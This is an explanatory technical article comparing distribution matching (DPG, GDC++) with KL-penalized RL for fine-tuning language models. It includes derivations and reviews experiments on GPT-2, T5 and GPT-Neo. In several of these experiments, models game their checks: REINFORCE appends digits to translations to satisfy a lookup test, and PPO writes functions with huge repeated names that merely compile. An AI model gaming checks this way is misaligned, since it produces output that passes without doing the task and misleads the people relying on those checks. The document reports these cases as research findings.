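# Distribution matching compared with KL-penalized reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models

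## Two training methods and the target they share

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further after it has learned from a large body of text. They do this to make the model follow instructions, stay on a topic, write code that compiles or prove theorems. Much fine-tuning relies on a reward, a function r(x) that gives each output x a number. The reward can come from a program, such as a proof checker that returns 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. It can also come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer.

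A model trained on reward alone often ends up producing only a handful of high-scoring outputs, or text that no longer reads as language. KL-penalized reinforcement learning (RL) counters this by subtracting from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In distribution matching, the developer specifies the distribution of outputs that the finished model should have, called the target distribution, and then fits the model to it. The penalized RL objective also has a target distribution.

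In both methods, the reference model a is the model before fine-tuning, and a(x) is the probability it gives to the whole output x. The policy π is the model being trained, which starts as a copy of a. The target distribution is p. For a model that answers prompts, each prompt has its own a, π and p, and training averages over prompts.

### Rewards, gradients and divergences

The simplest objective is the average reward of the policy's outputs, E_π[r(x)] = Σ π(x)·r(x). Its gradient follows from the identity ∇π(x) = π(x)·∇log π(x):

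∇E_π[r(x)] = Σ r(x)·∇π(x) = E_π[r(x)·∇log π(x)]

Each training step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples outputs from the policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the average of ∇log π(x) under π is zero. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward therefore doesn't change the average gradient, and a good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

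Most KL-penalized training has used PPO (proximal policy optimization) or a related method. PPO samples outputs from a slightly older copy of the policy and compares new and old token probabilities. Once their ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further away no longer improves the objective, which keeps each update small. The derivation below does not depend on PPO, which is only one approximate way to optimize the penalized objective (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

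Nothing in the average reward favors variety. A policy that always returns the same top-scoring output reaches the maximum. To measure drift, both methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(p||π), averages over the outputs of the target p and becomes large when the policy π gives almost no probability to an output that is likely under the target. Reverse KL, KL(π||p), averages over the policy's outputs and becomes large when the policy produces an output that has almost no probability under the target. An output that the policy never produces contributes nothing to reverse KL, however likely it is under the target. Forward KL is therefore usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

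Forward KL is the more familiar of the two in practice, if not by name, because pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimize it, with the training data as the target (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*).

### The target behind the KL penalty

KL-penalized RL maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π||a)

where β, the penalty strength, sets how much reward a given amount of drift must earn. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average:

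J(π) = E_π[r(x) − β·log(π(x)/a(x))]

Taking out the factor −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β·E_π[log(π(x) / (a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)))]

The expression a(x)·exp(r(x)/β) is a set of positive scores that do not sum to 1. Let Z be their sum, known as the partition function, and let p(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Substituting Z·p(x) for the scores yields

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π||p)

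Because Z does not depend on the policy, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to p, and the optimal policy is p itself. This tilted target p is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A smaller β makes p sharper.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved the result in this form in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They note that Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the KL penalty to language models in 2019, had mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it. The mathematics is older still, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which restates the proof, describes the result as known in the literature that treats control as probabilistic inference.

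Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tilted target is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which looks for the closest approximation to the posterior among distributions that can be sampled from, because the posterior itself cannot be. On this reading, the penalty is part of the training goal as well as a way to keep training stable. The reading also separates two ways to fail, since a developer can choose a bad target or approximate a good one badly. It does not show that the posterior is a desirable target. Someone who needs a single best answer has little use for a distribution over answers, and a designer who values variety could try to include it in the reward.

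KL-penalized RL involves two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. One is the penalty in the objective, which measures drift from the reference model. The other measures distance to the target and appears only when the objective is rearranged. Reversing the penalty from KL(π||a) to KL(a||π) changes the target to β·a(x)/(λ − r(x)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so it does not turn KL-penalized RL into forward-KL matching of the tilted target. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the reversed penalty is equivalent to keeping the usual one and replacing the reward with an increasing, convex function of it.

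Many tasks have a yes/no test b(x) instead of a graded reward. For these tasks, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) proposed the filtered target p(x) = a(x)·b(x)/Z, where a is the reference model and Z is the share of its outputs that pass. This target removes every output that fails and keeps the relative probabilities of those that pass. Among all distributions c that produce only passing outputs, p is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. This is because a(x) = Z·p(x) wherever c has any mass, so KL(c||a) = KL(c||p) − log Z, which is smallest when c = p.

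With a 0/1 reward, the tilted target approaches the filtered one as β goes to zero, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. The training methods do not converge in the same way. As β shrinks, the reward term dominates the gradient of the reverse KL, and at β = 0 the objective is plain average reward, with no term to preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers. Some developers set β to zero, and according to Huang and colleagues, the target is then the current policy restricted to its own correct outputs, which in practice shifts as training goes on.

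Explicit matching also allows targets that no reward on single texts can specify. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of a model's generated biographies to be about women, which is a property of the whole collection. They multiplied a(x) by the exponential of a weighted sum of text features and adjusted the weights until the features' averages reached the desired values. The formula resembles a tilted target, but finding the weights requires considering the whole distribution.

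### Fitting the policy to an explicit target

A formula for p(x) scores outputs but does not generate them. If sampling from p were easy, one could draw a large set of texts and train on it in the ordinary way. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduced the distributional policy gradient (DPG) for cases where it is not. DPG minimizes forward KL, and the derivation is short. Only the term −Σ p(x)·log π(x) in KL(p||π) depends on the policy, so

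∇KL(p||π) = −Σ p(x)·∇log π(x)

This is an average over samples from p, which are unavailable. Multiplying and dividing by π(x) turns it into an average over samples from the policy:

∇KL(p||π) = −E_π[(p(x)/π(x))·∇log π(x)]

The ratio p(x)/π(x) is an importance weight that corrects for sampling x from π instead of p. A training step has the same form as in REINFORCE, with this ratio in place of the reward, so researchers call the ratio a pseudo-reward.

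The average pseudo-reward is Σ π(x)·p(x)/π(x) = Σ p(x) = 1 for every policy, so DPG does not maximize it, despite the resemblance. Korbak and colleagues explain this using gradients. When a quantity R depends on the policy's own parameters, the gradient of its average is the sum of two parts, E_π[R·∇log π] and E_π[∇R]. For the penalized reward r − β·log(π/a), the second part is −β times the average of ∇log π, which is zero, so the usual policy gradient is exact. For p/π, the second part cancels the first. DPG follows only the first part, which is the negative gradient of forward KL.

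In practice, one knows the scores P(x) = Z·p(x) but not the normalizing constant Z. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) estimates Z as the average of P(x)/π(x) over samples from the policy π. Since Z stays the same throughout training, one running average can include estimates from every stage. Korbak and colleagues showed that Z also serves as a baseline, which turns the weight into p(x)/π(x) − 1.

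Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting the above version of DPG to converge, which they attributed partly to the constantly changing sampling distribution. They instead drew samples from a fixed proposal distribution q, weighted them by P(x)/q(x), and replaced q with the current policy only when the policy had become measurably better. On artificial binary strings, where they could sample directly from the target, the resulting model's average cross-entropy on test data was within 2% of that from ordinary training on such samples. If q stays equal to the reference model throughout and the target is a filtered one, the weight is 1/Z for outputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. DPG then reduces to generating texts, discarding the failures and training on what remains.

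### Three outputs worked through

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, with reference probabilities a(x) of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards r(x) of 0, 1 and 1, and let β = 1. The scores a(x)·exp(r(x)) are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.272, which sum to Z = 1.687. Dividing each score by Z gives the tilted target.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model a | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
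| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted target p | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| At the start (π = a): p/π | 0.59 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| At the start: log(p/π) | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A later policy π | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Later: p/π | 0.85 | 0.85 | 16.1 |
| Later: log(p/π) | −0.17 | −0.16 | 2.78 |

DPG uses p/π as its pseudo-reward, where p is the target distribution and π is the policy. KL-penalized RL uses r − β·log(π/a), where a is the original model. With β = 1, this equals log(p/π) plus the constant log Z, so the methods can be compared by comparing p/π with its logarithm. At the start of training, the two methods behave almost alike. Both lower the first output's probability relative to the others, and the standard deviation of the pseudo-reward over the policy's samples is 0.50 for DPG and 0.49 for KL-penalized RL.

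The later policy has nearly lost the third output. Under DPG that output has a weight of 16.1, roughly nineteen times that of the other two. The standard deviation has risen to 1.52 for DPG and fallen to 0.29 for the logarithm. About 53% of 64-sample batches don't contain the third output at all. Every weight in such a batch is 0.85, so without a baseline the update makes outputs 1 and 2 more likely and the third even less likely. When a batch does contain the third output, the update swings sharply the other way. The baseline changes the weights of 0.85 to −0.15, so batches without the third output do less damage, but it doesn't remove the large weight on that output when it appears.

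The large weight that makes DPG's updates noisy also brings lost outputs back. On average, the third output contributes its probability times its weight to the DPG update, or 0.01 × 16.1 = 0.161, which is exactly its share of the target. Under reverse KL it contributes 0.01 × 2.78, or 0.028. Reverse KL is steadier partly because it does less to recover lost outputs. Developers can trade some of this recovery for stability. Kruszewski and colleagues, working with a generalization of DPG, cap the weight minus one at 10. In the example, the cap would reduce 15.1 to 10, which would make the gradient steadier, but it would no longer point exactly at the target.

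The logarithm also causes problems, but at the opposite extreme, where the target is much less likely than the policy. When it is a thousand times less likely, p/π − 1 is about −1, while log(p/π) is −6.9. Go and colleagues see these large negative values as a reason why reverse KL drives policies away from large regions and into narrow ones. With a filtered target, the reverse KL can be infinite. Filtering the example for reward 1 gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), and any policy that still produces the first output has infinite reverse KL.

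Which estimate is noisier also depends on how close the policy is to its target. Huang and colleagues compared reverse-KL training on the policy's own samples with forward-KL training on samples from a fixed teacher model. When policy and teacher coincide, the reverse-KL gradient is zero for every sample, because the logarithm of their probability ratio is 0, while the forward-KL gradient still fluctuates around zero. When the two are far apart, the reverse-KL gradient can be the noisier one, by an arbitrarily large factor under certain conditions. In DPG, the baseline removes the forward-KL noise at p = π, because the weight minus the baseline is 1 − 1 = 0.

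### Same optimum or different ones

Both divergences are zero when π = p and positive otherwise. If the policy can match the target exactly, both methods therefore have the target as their optimum, and any difference in their results comes from the path training takes and where it stops. If the policy can't match the target exactly, the two methods can have different optima because they use different divergences to measure how close the policy is to the target.

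In an extreme case, the target gives probability 0.5 to "yes yes" and 0.5 to "no no", but the policy chooses its two words independently. Minimizing forward KL matches the frequency of each word, so all four combinations get probability 0.25. The policy produces both valid answers, but half its outputs have zero probability under the target. Minimizing reverse KL rules out those invalid outputs, which an independent policy can do only by always producing "yes yes" or always producing "no no", so it never produces the other valid answer.

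A real language model conditions each word on those before it, so it would fit this target easily. A filter such as "the proof is valid" is harder. To match the filtered target exactly, the model would have to compute, at every word, how likely each continuation is to end in a valid proof, and a network of fixed size should not be expected to do this without error. The gap between the target and the closest policy the model can represent is wider for methods that leave most of the model unchanged. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), for example, adjusts a model only by adding vectors just before its final layer. The optimum of the penalized objective is then the steered policy with the smallest reverse KL to the tilted target.

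For large models, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is the different optima or the different paths. Kruszewski and colleagues leave the question open and suggest starting training near forward KL, moving gradually toward reverse KL, and checking whether the finished model keeps more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout.

### Measures

Constraint satisfaction is the share of the policy's outputs that pass the test or, for a graded feature, the feature's average value. In the example, it is 0.40 for the reference model and 0.64 for the tilted target. Studies usually report it with KL(π||a), which measures the policy's drift from the reference model.

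Distinct-n measures repetition within a text. It is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words among six, so its Distinct-1 is 0.83. Self-BLEU measures repetition across texts. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of others. Self-BLEU compares each of a model's outputs with the rest in this way, and lower is better. Self-BLEU-5 counts sequences of up to five words. Both measures are needed because a policy that returns one well-formed sentence ten thousand times can have perfect Distinct-1 and the worst possible Self-BLEU.

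Entropy, −Σ π(x)·log π(x), measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Go and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so that length does not inflate it. The natural comparison for a policy's entropy is the target's entropy, since more is not always better. In the three-output example, the reference model has an entropy of 0.90, the target 1.01 and the later policy 0.73. A policy that reached this target would be more varied than the reference model, because the reward moves probability away from that model's most likely output.

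For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples for a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four samples, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Results are then averages over problems. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k for a large k measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never the others scores 0.5 at any k. One that solves every problem 10% of the time scores 0.1 at k = 1 and 0.999 at k = 64.

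### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison should use the same target for both methods. In the example, a perfectly trained policy satisfies the constraint 64% of the time if its target is the tilted one with β = 1, and 100% of the time if it is the filtered one. If an experiment uses a different one of these targets for each method, its results combine that gap with any effect of the training method. The two methods can share a tilted target, but they can't exactly share a filtered one because the reverse KL to it is infinite.

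The methods should also have the same sampling budget. Generating and scoring outputs takes much of the compute, and a method with noisy gradients can look good if it is allowed larger batches. Korbak and colleagues therefore plot results against the number of samples rather than the number of updates. Kruszewski and colleagues give every method 512 outputs per step for 200 steps, and they estimate Z from those outputs, so DPG needs no extra outputs.

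Finally, the measure should not be either method's own training objective. Forward KL to the target, which Khalifa and colleagues report as a result, favors DPG because DPG minimizes it. Constraint satisfaction favors REINFORCE, which maximizes exactly that when the reward is yes/no. The choice of measure can change which policy ranks higher. Compare the later policy from the table, (0.42, 0.57, 0.01), with a second one, (0.63, 0.28, 0.09), which has kept the third output but still produces the unrewarded one too often. The first is better by reverse KL to the target, at 0.136 against 0.155, but twice as bad by forward KL, at 0.309 against 0.154.

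## First comparisons on GPT-2, T5 and GPT-Neo

The first direct comparisons of DPG with KL-penalized RL on pretrained language models came from three linked studies by Naver Labs Europe, published between 2020 and 2022. The models were small even for the time, with at most 125 million parameters, and no output was longer than 200 tokens. All three studies used the same two RL baselines, REINFORCE without a KL penalty and the PPO method of Ziegler and colleagues with one. During PPO training, a controller raises β when the policy's drift from the reference model exceeds a preset value and lowers it when the drift is smaller. The Naver researchers set this value to 6.0 in every experiment, and many of their findings about PPO depend on that setting.

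### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, on 17 tasks, each with a yes/no test. Nine tests required a particular word, such as "US", which GPT-2 already writes in about 700 of every 100,000 texts, or "amusing", which it writes in 6. Four tests required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers, and four required a classifier to label the text as, for example, very positive or clickbait. Every text was 25 or 40 tokens long.

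Their method, generation with distributional control (GDC), has two stages. The developer first turns the constraints into a target distribution (for a yes/no test, the filtered target), then fits the policy to it with a version of DPG. Rare words make the second stage hard. If the training texts come from GPT-2 itself, a text without the required word has a weight of zero. "Vampire" appears in 9 texts out of 100,000, so about five out of six batches of 2,048 texts would contain no examples and produce no update.

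The remedy is the one that Parshakova and colleagues had used, a proposal distribution q that improves along with the policy. They used a validation set to decide when to update q. Khalifa and colleagues had none, so their version, KL-adaptive DPG, estimates how far the policy and the proposal each are from the target by forward KL, and replaces q when the policy is closer. The estimate needs only texts from q and the unnormalized scores P(x):

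KL(p||π) = −log Z + (1/Z)·E_q[(P(x)/q(x))·log(P(x)/π(x))]

They tested this step on three words of different rarity, with three random seeds each. Training converged much more slowly when the proposal stayed fixed, and the gap was larger for rarer words.

Averaged over the 17 tasks, REINFORCE satisfied the tests soonest and drifted furthest from GPT-2. PPO ended with slightly higher satisfaction than GDC, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. GDC improved smoothly and stayed closest to GPT-2, but it still did not fully satisfy the tests when training stopped.

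For the "very positive" task, Khalifa and colleagues drew 10,000 texts from each finished model. REINFORCE produced strings such as "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". A second REINFORCE baseline, which used the unnormalized target score P(x) as its reward, produced the same sentence all 10,000 times: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Maximizing P(x) leads to the single most likely text that meets the constraint, which is very different from matching the target distribution. PPO produced the same sentence 4,418 times and another piece of newspaper boilerplate 3,560 times, so two texts made up about 80% of its output. Each of the GDC texts printed in the paper occurred once.

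The KL penalty did not prevent this collapse. A policy that always returns the same text x has a KL divergence from the reference model of only −log a(x), where a(x) is the probability the reference model gives x. The divergence is below 6.0 whenever that probability is above 1 in 403, and boilerplate that GPT-2 has memorized could plausibly be that likely. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar lack of variety under PPO in 5 of the 17 tasks.

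In this comparison, GDC trained on eight times as many texts as the RL baselines, because it used batches of 2,048 texts instead of 256 for the same number of updates. The larger batches could account for some of GDC's smoother training.

To find out why GDC stops short of 100% constraint satisfaction, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 without DPG. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained on 4,100 of those. These texts are exact samples from the filtered target distribution, so this is forward-KL training without importance weights. The validation loss was lowest when 56% of the model's texts contained the word, and with further training the model overfitted to the training texts. Noisy importance weights therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, although 4,100 texts is a small training set and a larger one might have raised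 the figure.

Removing the last failures also lowers forward KL only slightly. A policy that fails 44% of the time but otherwise matches the target perfectly has a forward KL of log(1/0.56), or 0.58, compared with about 6 for the original GPT-2 on this task.

### Constraints on a whole collection

For the experiment on biographies of women, Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Judged by their pronouns, 7.4% of the biographies the model then wrote were about women. GDC raised the share to about 36%, against a target of 50%.

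The target distribution itself may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers stopped adjusting λ, the weight on the feature "about a woman", once the squared error in the estimated share fell below 0.01. That allows an error of ten percentage points, so a search that began at 7.4% and aimed for 50% could have stopped near 40%.

A second experiment had four target shares at once: 40% each for biographies of scientists and artists, and 10% each for business and sports. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, and business stayed close to its initial 10.9%. Other experiments combined the two kinds of constraint, for example by requiring every biography to be about an athlete and half of them to be about women. The sports version reached 92.9% athletes and 31.9% women. The science version, which started from 1.2% scientists, reached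 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women.

These experiments had no RL baseline. Korbak and colleagues repeated this kind of task two years later and left out REINFORCE and PPO, arguing that these methods' objectives cannot handle such constraints. That is correct for a reward on its own, since a reward of 1 for every biography of a woman pushes the share of such biographies toward 100%.

The comparison is less clear when RL includes a KL penalty. GDC's target for the single constraint is the same as the tilted target for that reward at β = 1/λ. Going from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the odds by 0.926/0.074, or 12.5, so λ = ln 12.5 = 2.53 and β = 0.40. PPO with that reward and a fixed β of 0.40 would have had the same optimum. GDC adds a procedure for finding the weights, which becomes valuable when several features interact. Neither study included a direct comparison, although one was possible.

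### The effect of subtracting Z

The main practical contribution of Korbak and colleagues was to use Z as a baseline in KL-adaptive DPG. When texts come from a proposal q, each text's weight changes from P(x)/q(x) to

(P(x) − Z·π(x))/q(x)

With a filtered target, a text that fails the test now has a negative weight instead of zero. Training therefore lowers its probability, and even a batch in which every text fails produces an update. This matters most when the required feature is rare.

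They called the new version GDC++ and tested it on ten tasks with GPT-2 small. Six tasks applied a yes/no test to each text. Two of these checked for a single word ("amazing" or "WikiLeaks"), two checked for words from a list (science or politics), and two used a sentiment classifier (positive or negative). Another two tasks specified what share of the texts should have a given feature, as in the biography experiments, and the last two combined both kinds of requirement.

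The baseline helped most clearly with small batches. On the "amazing" task with 256 texts per batch, GDC++ reached 50% satisfaction after 1 million texts, while GDC never reached it. With 2,048 texts per batch, GDC++ needed 4 million texts to reach the same level.

In the main comparison, every method used batches of 512, which removed the 2020 study's imbalance in batch size. The baseline brought modest gains. GDC++ satisfied the constraint more often than GDC in seven of ten tasks and stayed closer to the reference model in all ten. On the politics list, GDC++ satisfied the constraint 49% of the time, compared with 58% for GDC.

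### Drift beyond what the task requires

PPO satisfied the test more often than GDC++ in five of the six yes/no tasks, often by a wide margin, but it also drifted further in those five. Comparing the methods therefore requires a way to tell whether PPO had to drift further to satisfy the test more often.

For any satisfaction rate s there is a least possible drift. The distribution that achieves it leaves the relative probabilities among passing texts unchanged, and likewise among failing texts, and only shifts probability from the second group to the first. If the reference model passes at rate Z, the least drift is

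s·log(s/Z) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − Z))

This closest distribution is a tilted target for some β. A policy's drift above the minimum equals the reverse KL from the policy to that tilted target, by an identity that Khalifa and colleagues use to derive their targets. KL-penalized RL minimizes this kind of divergence, so measuring excess drift does not inherently favor DPG.

The table gives the satisfaction and drift that Korbak and colleagues report, and the excess computed from those two values. The pass rates are calculated from their estimates of the forward KL between the target and the original GPT-2, which equals −log Z.

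| Task | GPT-2's pass rate | PPO: satisfaction | PPO: drift | PPO: excess | GDC++: satisfaction | GDC++: drift | GDC++: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.24% | 82% | 5.88 | 1.4 | 69% | 4.74 | 1.2 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 0.02% | 68% | 6.03 | 0.8 | 77% | 7.53 | 1.5 |
| Science list | 6% | 100% | 5.88 | 3.1 | 54% | 2.11 | 1.3 |
| Politics list | 7% | 100% | 5.92 | 3.3 | 49% | 1.35 | 0.7 |
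| Positive | 13% | 98% | 5.98 | 4.1 | 60% | 1.88 | 1.3 |
| Negative | 12% | 95% | 6.00 | 4.2 | 51% | 1.63 | 1.2 |

The methods are about equally efficient on the two rare-word tasks. On the other four tasks, PPO drifts three to four units more than its satisfaction rate requires, while GDC++ drifts only about one unit more.

PPO's drift is close to 6.0 in every row because that is the controller's preset value. But with a 0/1 reward, the optimum of the penalized objective never drifts by more than −log Z, the drift of the filtered target, no matter how small β becomes. This limit is 2.79 for the science list and 2.06 for positive sentiment. On the four tasks where the limit is below 6.0, a perfectly trained policy would stay below the preset value, and the controller would keep lowering β. The setting in effect removed the penalty on these tasks until the policy had drifted much further than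 the task required. For "amazing" and "WikiLeaks" the limits are 6.02 and 8.54, so a preset value of 6.0 is reasonable, and PPO does as well as GDC++ or better on both. The large excess drift on the other four is thus at least partly a result of how the researchers set up PPO, and a preset value of 2 or 3 might have removed much of it.

PPO and GDC++ differ less in diversity than in drift. Self-BLEU-5 is between 0.80 and 0.82 for the original model, between 0.88 and 0.92 for PPO and between 0.86 and 0.91 for GDC++. Distinct-1 is nearly the same for PPO and GDC++. The PPO texts printed for "amazing" are fluent and all different, and someone who mainly wanted the word to appear would probably choose PPO for that task. REINFORCE satisfied all six tests every time but drifted by between 65 and 117. One of its "WikiLeaks" texts, which trails off into "committee chair committee chair", occurred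 570 times in 10,000 samples.

Both GPT-2 studies also report forward KL to the filtered target, a measure that strongly favors DPG. On the science list, GDC++ scores 1.78 and PPO 6.10. The original GPT-2 scores 2.79, better than PPO, although it passes the test 6% of the time and PPO passes it essentially always. Reverse KL to the same target would give the opposite ranking, with 3.1 for a PPO policy that never fails and infinity for GDC++, which fails 46% of the time.

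Some of the forward-KL estimates are also wrong. Korbak and colleagues list a value of 0.00 for PPO on "WikiLeaks", which would mean a perfect match to the target. But the policy omits the word 32% of the time, so its forward KL must be at least log(1/0.68), or 0.39. The estimate depends on sampling texts that contain a very rare word, and a small sample may contain none. Korbak and colleagues report no error bars for the main results and say that random seeds made a negligible difference. This is more plausible for the large gaps in the table than for the small ones between GDC and GDC++.

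### One normalizing constant per prompt

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extended DPG to models that translate, summarize or otherwise respond to prompts. Each prompt c then has its own filtered target and normalizing constant Z_c.

With a single target, leaving out Z only rescales every update, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. With many prompts, Z_c differs from prompt to prompt, so one learning rate can't correct for all of them. Suppose the reference model passes the test 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% on another. If training divides by the same constant for both, the first prompt initially has fifty times as much influence on the average update. Easy prompts then dominate, although the model needs to change most on the hard ones. Dividing each weight by its own Z_c gives all prompts equal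 influence.

Conditional DPG re-estimates Z_c at each step, from only 32 or 64 of the policy's outputs for each of 32 prompts. The estimate is rough when passing outputs are rare. In the translation task below, the initial pass rate was 0.6%. If every prompt had that rate, 82% of them would have no passing output among 32 samples and would contribute nothing. For a prompt with exactly one passing output, the estimate of Z_c would be 1/32, and that output would get a weight of 32 instead of the correct 167. Hard prompts therefore still have too little influence early in training, but the problem shrinks as more of the policy's outputs pass.

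Korbak and colleagues tested the correction by running the same algorithm with one constant for all prompts. The version with separate constants did much better in translation and summarization. In summarization, the version with a single constant began to move away from its target again after about 500 epochs. The two versions performed similarly on Python code, where Z_c varied less from prompt to prompt.

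### Digits in French translations

The translation task was deliberately artificial. T5-small, a text-to-text model, had to translate English sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings into French but write numbers as digits, such as "2" instead of "deux" for "two". A table lookup checked that every number word from "one" to "nine" in the English sentence had its corresponding digit somewhere in the translation. Korbak and colleagues used 5,000 English sentences for training and another 5,000 for evaluation. They used human translations only to compute BLEU.

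Conditional DPG raised the satisfaction rate from 0.006 to 0.7 with almost no loss of BLEU. A small loss was unavoidable because the human translations almost never use digits. The changes in the printed examples are minimal, such as "Six mois" becoming "6 mois" while the rest of the sentence stays the same.

REINFORCE also satisfied the test, but its model did so by appending the digits to the end of every translation, which ensures that the required ones are present. Its BLEU score collapsed. In several printed examples, the digits also replace most of the translation. One output repeats "Monsieur Président", switches briefly to German and then consists almost entirely of digits.

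The same examples show a fault in the test. A correct French translation of "a particularly thorny question, and one that has been cause for most debate" contains no number, but the lookup table requires a "1". The test therefore rejects the fluent translation from conditional DPG and accepts the string of digits from REINFORCE.

Korbak and colleagues observe that PPO with the KL penalty stayed too close to the original model. An overly strong penalty is an unlikely explanation. They started β at 0.2. For a sentence with a pass rate of 0.6%, the tilted target at that β has a satisfaction rate of 47%, and the controller lowers β further while the drift is below 6.0. The objective therefore favored a large change, and PPO failed to make it. REINFORCE learned to produce digits with the same learning rate and batch size, so the cause probably lies in PPO's other settings or its implementation.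 This result is therefore weak evidence about KL-penalized RL in general.

### Summaries and Python functions

For summarization, Korbak and colleagues again used T5-small, with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. To reduce invented names, they counted a summary as passing if it contained at least four named entities, such as people, places or organizations, and all of them occurred in the article.

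The study reports these results as curves. Conditional DPG was the only method whose forward KL to the target fell steadily. Its summaries contained more names, a larger share of those names came from the article, and the summaries included more of the names found in the human-written ones. Their ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the human-written summaries, also rose, although training never used the human-written summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model mentioned too few names and that the constraint happened to correct this. In an example about an injured footballer, "the 33-year-old midfielder" becomes "Steven Pienaar" in the opening sentence, but the summary still fails the test.

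REINFORCE produced summaries full of names, many of them irrelevant or invented, and ROUGE-L fell. The printed examples copy long passages from the articles and misspell some of the names, so that Pienaar also appears as "Pienanar". PPO again stayed very close to the original model.

The code experiments used GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. Given the first line of a Python function, the model had to write the rest. In one task the function had to compile, and in the other it had to follow Python's official style guide, PEP 8, with no violations. The original model's functions compiled about 40% of the time and averaged four style violations each. Conditional DPG raised the compilation rate to about 65% and reduced the number of violations. The length of the functions and the size of their syntax trees, a rough measure of how much logic a program contains, stayed near their original values.

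"Compiles" is a weak requirement here because Python checks only the syntax of a function definition and does not run the body. A function can therefore pass even if it does nothing or refers to variables that don't exist. The outputs of the two RL baselines changed in different ways under this requirement. REINFORCE moved toward shorter functions, which have fewer places for an error. PPO moved toward longer functions with smaller syntax trees and very long, repetitive names, which Python accepts. One such name repeats the word "headers" dozens of times, joined by underscores.

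PPO degenerated on code, although it had barely changed the model in translation with the same penalty settings. The preset drift of 6.0 helps explain the code result. When 40% of functions already compile, restricting the model to functions that compile requires a drift of only about 0.9. A controller that lowers β until the drift reaches 6.0 therefore allows a lot of unnecessary change, as it did on the easier GPT-2 tasks. Even so, a poorly chosen β is a practical risk of KL-penalized RL that GDC with a filtered target avoids, because it has no β.

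### Tuning, shared authorship and reruns

All three studies used the same PPO settings, with an initial β of 0.2, a preset drift of 6.0 and a clipping range of 0.2. One configuration is unlikely to suit all of their tasks, since outputs ranged from 25 tokens for single-word tasks to 200 for translations, and the reference models' pass rates ranged from below 0.1% to about 40%. Each study lists only one value for every PPO setting, so readers can't tell how much tuning would have helped. Meanwhile, the researchers were improving their own method from one study to the next.

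Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman co-wrote all three papers. Some of the later comparisons also share authors with these papers. Korbak co-wrote the 2023 study by Go and colleagues, and Germán Kruszewski, who worked on the second and third papers, led the 2025 study.

The second study, from the same group, partly reran the first. It repeated GDC and PPO on GPT-2 small with equal batch sizes, and overall PPO again produced more satisfaction and GDC less drift. Rerunning the six yes/no tasks on GPT-2, with PPO's preset drift no higher than −log Z for each task, could test the excess drift and would take little compute.

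## Four divergences fitted to the same targets

In the GPT-2 comparisons, GDC and PPO differed in target, divergence and optimizer, so a gap between them could come from any of the three. Go and colleagues held the target and optimizer fixed and changed only the divergence, testing forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their method, f-DPG, works with a large family of divergences and with any target whose unnormalized scores are known.

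### One gradient formula for all f-divergences

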